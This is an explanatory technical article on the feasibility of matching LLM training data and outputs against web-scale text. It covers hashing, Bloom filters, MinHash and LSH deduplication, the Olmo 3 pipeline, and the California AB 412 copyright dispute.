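# Matching AI model outputs and training data against web-scale text: what is feasible

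## The claim that matching at web scale is infeasible

Text matching compares one body of text with another to find what they have in common. Plagiarism checkers and search engines depend on it. It also matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on a very large collection of documents, called a corpus, and the models sometimes reproduce parts of it word for word. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a modern corpus holds trillions of them. Checking whether a model is copying, or whether exam questions leaked into its training data, requires comparing text with a reference set, the collection against which new material is checked.

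People often say that nobody can match AI outputs and training data exhaustively against text at the scale of the web. Exhaustive matching means checking every item against every entry in the reference set, so that no match of the defined kind is missed. Most people who defend the claim in detail are worried about something other than what computers can do.

### Three jobs

Deduplication compares a corpus with itself. Developers use it to remove copied pages, which are common on the web, so that a model does not train on the same page hundreds of times. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes new tools for deduplicating trillions of tokens in one operation.

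Screening compares a corpus with a list, which may contain protected books, known illegal images, or the questions that developers will later use to test the model. Removing text that overlaps with those test questions is called decontamination.

Output checking compares what a model writes with a corpus, either the model's own training data or a wider one such as a search engine's index of the web. Deduplication and screening happen before training and can run for days, but output checking has to run on every answer, and if the aim is to block copied text, it runs while the user waits.

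### Three kinds of match

How hard any of these jobs is depends on what counts as a match. The table shows one passage in three forms.

| Kind of match | The passage as it reappears | What an exhaustive search has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The bridge closed on Monday after engineers found a crack in the north tower. | Find every place where this string occurs, character for character |
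| Near-duplicate | The bridge closed on Monday after inspectors found a crack in the north tower. | Find every text whose overlap with the original reaches a chosen score |
| Semantic match | Cracking in one of its supports forced the crossing to shut at the start of the week. | Put every candidate before some judge of meaning, human or machine |

For exact matches, the instruction leaves open only whether to compare whole documents or strings inside them. This choice matters because a long news report may contain the sentence about the bridge unchanged and still differ from every other document in the corpus. Once the choice is made, any two correct programs will return the same list, since two strings are either identical or not.

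Searching for near-duplicates requires a similarity measure and a threshold. A common measure counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words (or tokens, or characters), and divides the number of distinct n-grams that two texts share by the number that occur in either. The original sentence and its near-duplicate each contain twelve three-word runs. They share nine, and fifteen occur in all, so the score is 0.6. With single words, the score is 12/14, or 0.86. With a threshold of 0.8, a search using single words would therefore report the pair and a search using three-word runs would not, even if both searches were exhaustive.

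The semantic match shares only the words "in" and "the" with the original, so counting shared words will not find it. A program can score every pair of texts for similarity of meaning, but a different program would count different pairs as matches. Without an agreed test of whether two texts mean the same thing, no search for semantic matches can be called exhaustive.

### The arithmetic that makes it look hopeless

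The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, includes more than 300 billion pages, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. One estimate puts the archive's text at about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes.

N documents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so comparing every pair among 252.6 billion documents would take about 3 × 10²² comparisons. A computer making a billion comparisons per second would need roughly a million years, and a million such computers would need about a year. Comparing full web pages would take even longer, because a processor can compare two short codes in a billionth of a second but not two web pages.

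Output checking is no more practical. Reading a petabyte at 10 gigabytes a second takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, for each output checked. A chatbot that gave a million answers a day would need about 1.2 million of these scans running at once. Checking many answers in one pass would reduce the total work, but every user would still wait more than a day.

These calculations are correct, but they assume the least efficient method available. A program can find every identical document by sorting the collection, which places copies next to each other. Sorting N items takes on the order of N log₂ N steps, here about 10¹³, or some three billion times fewer than the number of pairs. A sorted index similarly avoids the 28-hour scan, because each step of a search halves the remaining possibilities, so searching a petabyte takes only about fifty steps. Exhaustive matching therefore does not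 require comparing everything with everything, at least when the match is exact. Near-duplicates are harder to find because no single sort order puts every pair of similar documents side by side.

### Who says it cannot be done

Most people who call web-scale matching infeasible assume it without arguing for it. The fullest arguments come from opponents of AB 412, a California bill that would require developers of generative AI to tell copyright owners which of their works were used in training. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "manifestly impossible" in a letter to the state senate on behalf of a coalition of industry groups (CalChamber, 2025).

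The main reasons given for this claim are legal and clerical. Copyright applies as soon as someone fixes a work in tangible form, so it covers nearly everything on the web, even a single tweet. No central database connects works with their owners, and the copyright register is not machine-readable, so developers would have to make billions of judgements about ownership. These reasons all concern the lack of a reference list of works and their owners, and faster computers would not provide one.

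Two of CalChamber's points concern matching itself. The first is that developers clean, divide and tokenise their data before training, so a rights holder's fingerprint of a file (a short code computed from the file and compared in its place) might match nothing. The second is that Content ID, YouTube's system for recognising copies of registered works in uploaded videos, covers far less material and far fewer rights holders than a training corpus would involve. The first point is weak for text, because tokens can be converted back into words and a developer can run the match before cleaning the data. A related but stronger point is that developers do not train on everything they collect, so a match in the raw collection does not prove that the model was trained on the page.

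The coalition describes the size of the task without estimating it, but its own figures allow an estimate. The U.S. Copyright Office issued 441,526 registrations in 2023. Comparing each of those works with each of 252.6 billion documents takes about 10¹⁷ comparisons, which a thousand computers working at the generous rate above would finish in 31 hours. Real comparisons of books with web pages would take much longer, but this estimate assumes brute force, and an index would reduce the number of comparisons needed.

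Mullin (2026) made a similar argument for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*. Mullin added that a software company can register its code without showing it to the public. Without access to that code, nobody can match a corpus against it.

Legislators narrowed the bill in response to technical objections. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of the June 2026 version, describes a duty to answer requests about particular registered works. A developer would have 30 days to search its training datasets with "approximate content fingerprints" or an equivalent, and the search would have to work despite excerpting, cropping and changes of file format. Searching for a short list of works is a much smaller task than cataloguing every work in the corpus. Opponents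 still called it infeasible, and one provision partly supports them. The owner would have to supply a registration number, but not a copy of the work in a form suitable for training. A program can't search for a work using only its registration number, though the developer could ask for other information it reasonably needed, perhaps a fingerprint. A committee held the bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), on 13 August 2026, so these duties have not been tested in practice.

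In court, developers argue that licensing, rather than matching, is impossible. Music publishers sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, over song lyrics, and Anthropic (2024) replied that no company could license enough text to train such a model "at any price". It was far more accommodating about matching. It told the court that it had already added guardrails for the 500 songs in the suit and had offered to extend them to everything else the publishers claimed to own. The publishers answered that the larger set was "constantly being updated" and pointed to a public list that gave song titles but not lyrics. Anthropic did object to the cost of removing lyrics from the training data for future models, though the amount is redacted in the public copy of the filing.

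The U.S. Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments before publishing *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). The report's introduction includes a warning about practicality, but it again concerns licences. The Office lists output filters among the safeguards that companies already use, and considers none of these safeguards infallible. It also records a disagreement over how well they work. Meta maintains that nobody can get more than 1% of any work out of its Llama model, while the music publishers call Anthropic's guardrails easy to evade. Neither side argues that the look-up takes too long.

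A computational argument does appear in research on program code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) calls classical fingerprinting impractical for corpora of billions of files because its search time grows in proportion to the corpus. The method it refers to, Winnowing, reduces each file to a set of short codes and looks for files that share codes. The paper uses 16-bit codes, which have only 65,536 possible values. In a corpus of a billion files, each value would point to at least 15,000 files on average, and these lists would lengthen as the corpus grew. Longer codes computed from longer runs of text would shorten these lists, so some of the slowness comes from the paper's settings.

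Gurioli and colleagues propose a way to make matching at web scale feasible. They first pick out 100 candidates with a search method whose running time grows with the logarithm of the corpus size, then rank those candidates by fingerprint. In a test on 100,000 snippets with some names changed, this did about as well as Winnowing on fragments of 30 tokens and up to 5.4% better on fragments of 60 tokens or more. The case for extending it to billions of snippets is theoretical. They also cite an exact-match index that traces generated text to its training data in 4.5 seconds on average, far less than 28 hours, but they object that small changes to the text defeat it.

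### Narayanan and Kapoor against Marcus

Some computer scientists think the problem is easy. After the New York Times sued OpenAI over near-verbatim copies of its articles, Narayanan and Kapoor's *Generative AI's end-run around copyright won't be resolved by the courts* (2024) proposed a filter separate from the model. As the model writes, the filter would look up the text in a web search index, which OpenAI could do through its partnership with Microsoft's Bing. If the text matched copyrighted content, the filter would replace it with a note. They considered this much better than instructions to the model, which users can get around with prompts, or further training, which leaves the memorized text inside the model. In a footnote, they acknowledged that the filter would have to recognize matches even when the wording changed. They thought this was solvable but expected others to disagree.

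They argued more broadly that copied outputs distract from the harm done by unlicensed training, and that companies could fix the outputs without changing their business.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objected in the comments under Narayanan and Kapoor's post. He and the artist Reid Southen had already shown that image generators reproduce film and game characters, and had judged output filtering unreliable. Marcus now suspected that filtering would "not work at all well for lesser-known works". Almost any user would recognise Mario, the video-game character, but one who received a near-copy of a particular wildlife photographer's picture of an otter would have no idea that the original existed.

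The objection is strong against one of the two image filters that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed, a classifier that recognises famous characters, because it depends on the characters being famous. The objection is weaker against a look-up, which compares an output with stored copies. A look-up finds an obscure photograph as readily as a famous one, provided that the photograph is in the index and the output has not changed it too much. Lesser-known works are likely to fail these two conditions, but the exchange included no test of either.

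### Four meanings of "infeasible"

The word covers four separate obstacles, and removing one of them does nothing about the others.

Sorting and indexing already make exact matching feasible at web scale, although a naive estimate suggests that matching would take too much computation. For near-duplicates and reworded text, the question is the recall of faster methods, meaning the share of true matches they find.

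Storage gets less attention. A petabyte fits on fifty 20-terabyte disks, although an index can be larger than the text it covers. A table with one bit for each pair of the 252.6 billion documents would take up four zettabytes, or four million petabytes. CalChamber objects on legal grounds that a company might have to keep a library of the works it trained on to answer owners' requests, and that keeping this library might itself infringe copyright. The worry has some basis. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a court ruled in 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but its retention of pirated copies was not, and the company then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement.

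A fast, inexpensive method is still useless if it misses reworded text, and making it faster does not help. Changing one word of the bridge sentence is enough to break an exact match. Gurioli and colleagues limited their system to verbatim copies and copies with changed names because a more heavily altered fragment may derive from one source or generalise over many, so nobody can define a single correct answer.

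Matching also requires access to both the training corpus and the works to look for. A developer has the corpus but may lack the works, as Anthropic did when it received song titles instead of lyrics, while an author usually has only the work. Gurioli and colleagues could build and test their system because the code they searched, a sample of the training data for the model StarCoder2, is public. They say the system would be useful for another model only if its developer opened the training data to search.

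## Exact fingerprints: hashes and Bloom filters

Sorting a collection puts identical documents next to each other, but sorting whole web pages means moving a petabyte of text. Sorting a short hash of each page moves much less data. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, often 128 bits (16 bytes). The same text always produces the same number, and two different texts almost never share one.

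To find copies, a program computes the hash of each document and looks it up in a table of the hashes of earlier documents. If the hash is there, the document is a copy. If not, the program adds the hash to the table. The hash determines where in the table to look, so a lookup takes about the same number of steps in a table of a billion entries as in one of a thousand. Checking a collection of N documents therefore takes N lookups instead of N(N − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons.

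Ettinger and colleagues used hashes in this way to build the corpus for Olmo 3. Filtering for quality and language left 38.7 billion documents. The same step, which cost about $11,300 in rented computing, also computed a 128-bit hash for each document. The hashes fit in 619 gigabytes. Removing exact copies left 12.7 billion documents, so about two-thirds of the filtered documents were redundant. The share was higher in *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, where removing copies reduced 786 million extracted texts to 111 million. For each unique text, the dataset also records the addresses and dates at which copies appeared, which preserves evidence of where the text came from.

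A hash table too large for one computer is easy to split. The pipeline in *CORTEX* (2026), a method for organising web corpora, divides each hash by the number of buckets and uses the remainder to choose a bucket. Identical texts have identical hashes and land in the same bucket, so separate machines can each search one bucket and together find the same matches as a single global search. Near-duplicates have unrelated hashes, so this method scatters them across buckets.

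Computing the hashes is fast too. *Accelerating Data Chunking in Deduplication Systems using Vector Instructions* (Udayashankar, Baba and Al-Kiswany, 2025) reports hashing 40 gigabytes of disk images in 2.27 seconds with xxHash3, a recent 128-bit hash function. At that rate, one computer could hash a petabyte in about 16 hours if its disks could deliver the data fast enough, and it would only have to do this once.

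### Why 128 bits are enough

When two different texts have the same hash, called a collision, a program comparing hashes will wrongly treat them as copies. Among n documents there are about n²/2 pairs, and with a good 128-bit hash each pair has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of colliding. The chance of any collision is therefore about n²/2¹²⁹. For 38.7 billion documents, that is 1.5 × 10²¹ divided by 6.8 × 10³⁸, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

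Shorter, 64-bit codes would not be safe, because the same calculation predicts about 41 collisions in the corpus. That might be tolerable when the only consequence is losing a few dozen web pages, but adding eight bytes per document practically eliminates collisions.

The calculation covers only accidental collisions. Someone can deliberately construct two texts that collide under a fast hash such as xxHash3, whose designers aimed for speed rather than resistance to attack. *RefinedGAW* takes its 128 bits from SHA-256, a slower cryptographic hash that makes such constructions much harder. Udayashankar and colleagues describe another safeguard in storage systems, which use a fast hash as a first check and then compare the matching data byte by byte.

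### Rolling hashes and repeated blocks

The hash of a whole document finds only copies of the whole document, not passages that reappear inside another one.

Storage systems have long had to deal with this problem, because successive backups of a disk are mostly the same. They cut the data into chunks, hash each chunk and store only the chunks they do not already have. The simplest rule is to cut every 8 kilobytes, but this fails if someone inserts a single byte near the start of a file. Everything after that byte shifts by one byte, so every later chunk has different contents and a different hash.

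Content-defined chunking avoids this by choosing the cuts based on the file's content. A program slides a window, for example 32 bytes wide, along the file and computes a hash at every position. It cuts the file wherever the last k bits of the hash are all zero. Each position has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of being a cut, so k = 13 gives chunks of about 8 kilobytes on average. An inserted byte affects only the windows that contain it, so later cuts move with the text and the chunks between them keep their hashes.

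Hashing every window from scratch would be slow, so programs use a rolling hash, which updates the previous value. In the Rabin–Karp version, the hash of a window of w bytes c₁, c₂, …, c_w is

H = c₁B^(w−1) + c₂B^(w−2) + … + c_w (mod M),

where B and M are fixed numbers. To slide the window by one byte, the program subtracts the term for the outgoing byte, multiplies the rest by B and adds the incoming byte:

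H′ = (H − c₁B^(w−1))B + c_(w+1) (mod M).

This takes the same few operations however wide the window is.

Content-defined chunks can save much more space than fixed-size ones. On 160 distributions of the Linux kernel, Udayashankar and colleagues saved 20% of the space with fixed 8-kilobyte chunks and a median of 46% with content-defined chunks.

Chunking algorithms vary a good deal in speed. In *Benchmarking Content-Defined Chunking Algorithms for Data Deduplication* (2026), Gregoriadis, Balduf and colleagues ran eight of them on the same machine. On random data, the classic Rabin hash processed 195 MiB per second and a newer rolling hash, Gear, processed 652. An algorithm called RAM, which compares byte values instead of hashing, reached 886, and fixed-size chunking reached 1,820. Udayashankar and colleagues ran RAM and similar algorithms at 6.5 to 29.9 gigabytes per second by using processor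 instructions that handle up to 64 bytes at once, though on different hardware and data.

RAM has the highest of those figures, but when Gregoriadis and colleagues ran it on source code without a maximum chunk size, the chunks averaged 121 kilobytes instead of the intended 2. Chunks that large rarely repeat exactly. Storage systems usually set a maximum size, which limits this problem. Gear is slower, at 652 MiB per second, but would still process a petabyte in 17 days on one stream, or in about four hours on a hundred.

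Chunking works better for backups than for checking model outputs. An 8-kilobyte chunk holds more than a thousand English words, so an answer that copies 200 words from an article contains no complete chunk and matches nothing. Finding short copied passages requires hashing much shorter pieces of text, which makes the table of hashes very large. In a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens, a new 50-token window begins at almost every token, and storing a 16-byte hash for each window would take about 74 terabytes.

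### How a Bloom filter works

Burton Bloom described a more compact table, the Bloom filter, in 1970. It consists of a row of bits, all initially 0, and k different hash functions that each map an item to a position in the row. The filter doesn't store the hashes themselves.

To insert an item, the program computes the item's k positions and sets the bit at each position to 1 if it isn't already.

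To query an item, the program computes the same k positions and reads the bits. If any of them is 0, the item is certainly absent, because inserting it would have set that bit to 1 and nothing sets a bit back to 0. A Bloom filter therefore never misses an item it contains. If all k bits are 1, the item is probably present, but other items may together have set those bits, producing a false positive.

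A larger row of bits makes false positives rarer. After n insertions into a row of m bits, the share of bits still at 0 is about exp(−kn/m). A filter uses its space best when half the bits are 0 and half are 1. An absent item then passes each of the k checks with probability 1/2 and passes all of them with probability ε = 1/2ᵏ, so k = log₂(1/ε). Setting exp(−kn/m) to 1/2 gives the size:

m/n = k/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 log₂(1/ε) bits per item.

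The length of the items does not appear in the formula. A 50-token window takes up no more room than a single word.

A Bloom filter with a false-positive rate of one in a million needs 28.8 bits per item. A filter covering every 50-token window of the 4.6-trillion-token corpus would therefore take about 16.5 terabytes, compared with 74 terabytes for the table of hashes.

The program can save most of that space by storing only non-overlapping windows (tokens 1 to 50, tokens 51 to 100, and so on). This cuts the number of windows by a factor of fifty and shrinks the filter to about 0.33 terabytes, which fits in the memory of a large server. Copied text may start anywhere relative to these windows, so the program has to check the 50-token window starting at each token of the model's output. The filter catches every copied run of 99 tokens, or roughly 75 English words, because a stored window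 starts after at most 49 tokens of the run, leaving at least 50 to cover it completely.

A shorter copied run is caught only if it contains a whole stored window. For a run of L tokens that starts at a random point, with L between 50 and 99, the probability of this is (L − 49)/50, which is 52% for 75 tokens and 2% for 50. Storing every window would catch all of these runs but take fifty times the storage.

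False positives also add up over many checks. An output of 1,000 tokens contains 951 windows, so at a rate of one in a million, about one output in a thousand would trigger a false alarm. A chatbot that gave a million such answers a day would produce about 950 false alarms a day. One remedy is to require two hits exactly 50 tokens apart. A filter with an error rate of one in a thousand, which needs half the space (about 0.17 terabytes), would then give a false alarm at only one in a million positions if errors are independent. But the shortest run that the filter is certain to catch would grow from 99 tokens to 149.

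A more compact filter could reduce the 16.5 terabytes to about 11.5 at best. Any filter with false-positive rate ε needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per item, according to *Binary Fuse Filters* (2022), and a Bloom filter uses 44% more than that. Several newer designs come close to the minimum, but they generally have to be built from a complete list of items and cannot be extended later.

An ordinary Bloom filter scatters an item's k positions across memory, and fetching them takes time. Blocked Bloom filters speed up queries by keeping those positions close together, but the most aggressive versions need 20% to 40% more space for the same error rate, according to *ZOR filters* (2026).

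### Data Portraits

In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) built a filter of non-overlapping windows for the Pile, a public training corpus of 825 GiB. They used windows of 50 characters rather than 50 tokens, so the filter is certain to catch any copied run of 99 characters, about one long sentence. The filter takes up 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the text, and took around 12 hours to build on a machine with 40 cores.

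The measurements agree well with the formula. Marone and Van Durme aimed for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and measured 0.7 in 1,000. They calculated that a rate of 1 in 100 would need 18 gigabytes and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would need 36, compared with 27 for their own filter. Each tenfold reduction in errors therefore adds the same 9 gigabytes, as the formula predicts.

They also tested whether the filter could tell passages from the Pile apart from New York Times paragraphs published three years after the Pile was assembled. The filter and a full-text search engine both classified every passage correctly, but the filter took 0.015 seconds per passage and the search engine took 11.28. The test used only about 5,500 words, and the search engine could not look for exact phrases, so the comparison is weak evidence about indexes built for that purpose. The evidence for the filter's own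 speed is stronger, since it checked 136,000 texts from other datasets in 16.5 seconds.

The 50-character window is a compromise. Shorter windows would catch shorter copies, but most of their matches would be common phrases. Marone and Van Durme found that only 1.6% of the 50-character strings in a large sample of the Pile recurred elsewhere in it, compared with 7.5% of 25-character strings and 79% of 10-character strings. Even 50-character strings can match without copying. One string in the new newspaper text matched the Pile because it contained the name of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. To handle such cases, the tool joins hits that lie exactly one window apart into a longer match. None of the new articles produced a joined match.

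People have used the tool on live model outputs. *StarCoder* (2023), a paper on a code-writing model, describes a 26-gigabyte filter of the model's training data. A code-editor plug-in queries the filter and highlights generated code that overlaps with that data. Marone and Van Durme ran the service on a single rented machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, and most queries took tens of milliseconds.

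The highlighting can't show where the code came from, because a Bloom filter keeps no record of which document set which bit. StarCoder's users need a separate search index to find the source. A filter is also easier to publish than the corpus behind it, because a reader can test a guess against the filter but can't read the text out of it. Non-overlapping windows also make the text harder to recover, because an attacker who knows one passage has to guess 50 more characters at once to extend it. If the filter held every window, the attacker could guess one character at a time.

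### What exact fingerprints miss

Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared exact and approximate matching on 13,197 prompts that real users had typed into a chatbot. Byte-exact matching flagged 5.81% of the prompts as duplicates. MinHash, which estimates how much wording two texts share, flagged 31.32% at a similarity threshold of 0.9. The MinHash figure is approximate because the method wrongly includes some pairs near the threshold and misses others, but the gap is too wide for these errors to explain much of it.

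How much exact matching misses depends on the material. Web servers deliver the same page repeatedly, and in the Olmo 3 corpus the exact-matching step removed 26 billion documents, while the MinHash step that followed removed about 3 billion. People seldom word similar requests identically, so exact matching misses more of those.

Hash functions are designed so that changing one character of a text changes about half the bits of its hash. The hashes of two almost identical texts are therefore no more alike than those of two unrelated texts. This happens even with changes a reader may not see, such as a curly quotation mark in place of a straight one, an extra space, or an "é" stored as an "e" followed by an accent instead of as a single character.

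Developers can remove many of these differences before hashing. The *CORTEX* pipeline converts characters to a standard form, merges runs of spaces and line breaks, and deletes invisible characters. *RefinedGAW* hashes its text without this clean-up, so it treats two pages as different if they differ by a single space. Cleaning works only if both sides do it in the same way, which is a practical obstacle for organisations that want to compare lists of hashes. The two datasets would have different hashes for the same page if their programs for extracting text from web pages kept different menus or captions.

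Tokenization causes a similar problem because each model family divides text into tokens differently. The same sentence becomes a different sequence of numbers for each family, so the hashes do not match. Even a single tokenizer may encode the first word of a passage differently after a space than after a line break. Converting the tokens back into characters before hashing solves both problems but requires processing the text again.

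Edits to the wording are harder to undo. Short windows can still reveal a match after a few edits, because a changed token affects only the windows that contain it. If one token changes in the middle of a 500-token passage, 401 of the 451 overlapping 50-token windows still match. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to clean training data. It looks up 13-token windows in a Bloom filter and treats a paragraph as a duplicate once the share of windows already in the filter passes a threshold, so it can still catch a lightly edited copy.

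Changing every 50th token, or 2% of the text, leaves no 50-token window intact, so the filter finds nothing even if it stores every window of the corpus. Shorter windows would survive such edits but match more ordinary phrases. A full paraphrase prevents matches at any useful window length. Schelpe applied byte-exact matching to paraphrased passages of software documentation, and it removed none of them.

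## Finding near-duplicate documents

A single edit changes a document's hash completely, so a search for edited copies has to compare smaller pieces. Most methods use overlapping n-grams, which researchers call shingles. The score from the bridge example, shared shingles divided by all the shingles in either text, is the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the two sets of shingles. The bridge sentences scored 0.6 with three-word shingles. Five-word shingles would give them only 0.33, because the changed word falls inside five of the ten shingles in each sentence.

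Changing one word lowers the Jaccard similarity, J, less in a long document than in a short one. If m scattered words change in a document of L words, about nm of the n-word shingles in each version no longer appear in the other, and J is about (L − nm)/(L + nm). At the common threshold of 0.8, nm/L can be at most 1/9. Two versions therefore count as near-duplicates only if at most one word in 45 changes, for five-word shingles, or one in 117, for 13-word shingles.

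*Zyda* (2024), which describes a training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, used 13-word shingles and tried similarity thresholds of 0.8 and 0.4. In a sample checked by hand, most matches at 0.8 looked very similar, while matches at 0.4 began to include duplicates in different formats.

### MinHash signatures

A long document has thousands of shingles, which makes even one comparison slow. MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, replaces the shingles with a short list of numbers. A program applies the same hash function to every shingle in two documents and keeps the smallest result for each document. The probability that the two results are equal is J.

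The bridge sentences, which together contain 15 different three-word shingles, show why. The hash function in effect puts these shingles in random order, so each has a 1 in 15 chance of coming first. The sentences have the same minimum if one of the nine shingles they share comes first, and different minimums if it is one of the other six, which each appear in only one sentence. The minimums therefore agree with probability 9/15, or 0.6.

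One hash function shows only whether two documents' minimums match, so programs repeat the process with k different functions. The k minimums form the document's signature, which has the same length however long the document is. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates J, with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k). For 286 functions and a true similarity of 0.8, that is about 0.024.

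Signatures make each comparison fast but don't reduce the number of pairs. In *FOLD*, Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared the signatures of every pair in a set of 3 million web pages, which took five days on a machine with 32 processor cores, or about 10 million comparisons a second. At that rate, comparing every pair among 12.7 billion documents would take roughly 250,000 years.

### Banding

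Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids most of these comparisons. A program splits each signature into b bands of r numbers, hashes each band into a single key, and puts documents with the same key for the same band into one bucket. Only pairs of documents that share at least one bucket become candidates for comparison.

All r numbers in a band agree with probability Jʳ. The band therefore fails to match with probability 1 − Jʳ, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ. The chance that the method proposes a pair is

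P = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ.

Ettinger and colleagues used 26 bands of 11 hash functions each for Olmo 3, or 286 in total. For a pair with J = 0.8, any given band matches with probability 0.8¹¹, or 0.086. The chance that none of the 26 bands match is 0.914²⁶, or 0.097, so the pair becomes a candidate about 90% of the time. The table also covers other similarities and two settings that need fewer hash functions.

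| Jaccard similarity | 26 bands of 11 | 16 bands of 8 | 8 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 9% | 24% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 61% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 95% | 77% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Longer bands make the method stricter, and more bands make it more lenient. No setting separates pairs exactly at a score of 0.8, so LSH misses some near-duplicates even when they are defined by a fixed score. At a threshold of 0.7, a standard LSH pipeline from IBM processed the 3 million pages in two hours instead of five days and found 92% of the near-duplicates that Bore and colleagues had found by brute force. Large groups of copies are easier to catch than single pairs, because two documents that share no bucket may each share one with a third.

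### SimHash and the search engines

SimHash reduces a document to one short code, often of 64 or 128 bits. A program hashes every shingle to that length, then sets each bit of the code to the value that most of the hashes have in that position. A small edit changes only a few shingles, so, unlike an ordinary hash, the code changes in only a few bits.

Library digitisation still uses SimHash. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti et al., 2026) used 128-bit SimHash codes to find pages in 983,004 Harvard volumes that Google's scanners had photographed twice. Two scans of a page usually produce slightly different text, so exact hashes would miss many of these duplicates. The team treated pages as duplicates if their codes differed in at most six bits, which corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.98. Rows of dots, common in tables and lists, biased the codes,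 so the team ignored shingles with fewer than four distinct characters.

Both methods grew out of web search. In 1997 Broder and colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation, which ran the AltaVista search engine, used shingles to cluster 30 million web pages. Moses Charikar published the idea behind SimHash in 2002. In 2006 Monika Henzinger compared the two methods on 1.6 billion pages at Google. Both were accurate for copies on different sites and poor for pages on the same site. Overall, half of the pairs that Charikar's method reported were real near-duplicates, compared with 38% for Broder's. In 2007 a Google study by Manku, Jain and Das Sarma found 64-bit SimHash codes adequate for 8 billion pages when codes that differed by at most three bits counted as a match. Such matches are easy to look up because, if a program cuts each code into four blocks, three changed bits can affect at most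 three of them, so at least one block still matches exactly.

### The Olmo 3 pipeline

The Olmo 3 team removed duplicates from its web data in three stages.

| Stage | Documents before | Documents after | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hashing | 38.7 billion | 12.7 billion | Identical documents |
| MinHash | 12.7 billion | 9.8 billion | Near-duplicate documents |
| Suffix array | 9.8 billion | 9.7 billion | Repeated strings of 500 bytes or more |

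MinHash would also have found identical documents, since their signatures are the same, but the team ran exact hashing first because it takes much less computation. Removing copies within each of the 104 Common Crawl releases cut the collection by 24%. Removing copies across releases then cut a further 43% of the original total, so most of the redundancy came from different crawls collecting the same text.

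For the MinHash stage, Ettinger and colleagues cut the documents into five-token shingles and applied the 26 bands of 11. They linked any two documents that shared a bucket and treated each connected group as a possible cluster of copies. These groups can include dissimilar documents, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C when A and C have little in common. They therefore checked each group again with three-token shingles. In groups of fewer than 500 documents, they computed the actual Jaccard similarity of every pair. This would have been too slow for larger groups, so they used a stricter LSH setting there, with 200 bands of 31. At that setting, a pair with J = 0.8 has only an 18% chance of matching directly, while a pair with J = 0.9 almost always matches. They kept the most recently crawled document from each final cluster.

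The last stage looked for repeated text, such as menus and legal notices, inside documents that were otherwise different. It used suffix arrays, which are sorted lists of every position in a text, to find every string of at least 500 bytes that occurred more than once. To avoid leaving stray fragments between the deleted strings, the program also deleted any span that began and ended with repeated strings and was at least 80% repeated text. This stage removed 14% of the bytes but few whole documents, leaving 36.5 trillion bytes.

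The team deduplicated its academic PDFs separately, using looser MinHash settings and no second check. Of the 160 million PDFs, 2.3% were near-duplicates, compared with 23% of the web documents that entered the MinHash stage.

### Copies in different shards

The exact-hashing stage covered the whole web collection. For the MinHash stage, Ettinger and colleagues split the 12.7 billion documents into 32 shards of about 400 million each and processed each shard separately, so this stage never compared near-duplicates in different shards.

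How much this matters depends on how the team assigned documents to shards. The team reports only that the shards were roughly equal in size. Sorting documents by web address would have put successive versions of a page together, while sorting them by crawl date would have separated them. Under random assignment, two near-duplicates land in the same shard 1 time in 32, or about 3%.

Deduplicating each shard separately removes a larger share of a large cluster than of a pair. If n near-copies fall at random into 32 shards and each shard keeps only one, about 32(1 − (31/32)ⁿ) of them survive. That leaves between 8 and 9 of 10 copies, about 31 of 100, and 32 of 1,000. A search of the whole collection would ideally leave one in each case.

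Measurements on other corpora suggest that the loss is large. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, ran MinHash over several finished datasets, each as a single shard, to check for duplicates that earlier cleaning had missed. This would have removed another 45% of the 2 billion documents in the study's own version of RefinedWeb, a corpus of web pages, which had been deduplicated in 16 shards. It would have removed almost nothing from the official RefinedWeb, which appears to have gone through MinHash as a single shard, although that release is only half the size.

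Copies also remain when research groups clean their corpora separately and someone later combines them. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) found that more than 40% of the tokens in the major Arabic web corpora were duplicated between sources.

Limited memory is the usual reason for deduplicating shards separately. According to *SlimPajama-DC* (2023), a study of training-data mixtures, the ordinary implementation of MinHash LSH ran out of memory on corpora of a trillion tokens. The remedy in *The Nordic Pile* (2023), which describes a corpus of Scandinavian languages, is to halve the shards and process every pair of them together. Olmo 3 would have needed 64 half-size shards and 2,016 runs instead of 32, though the program could have reused the MinHash signatures between runs.

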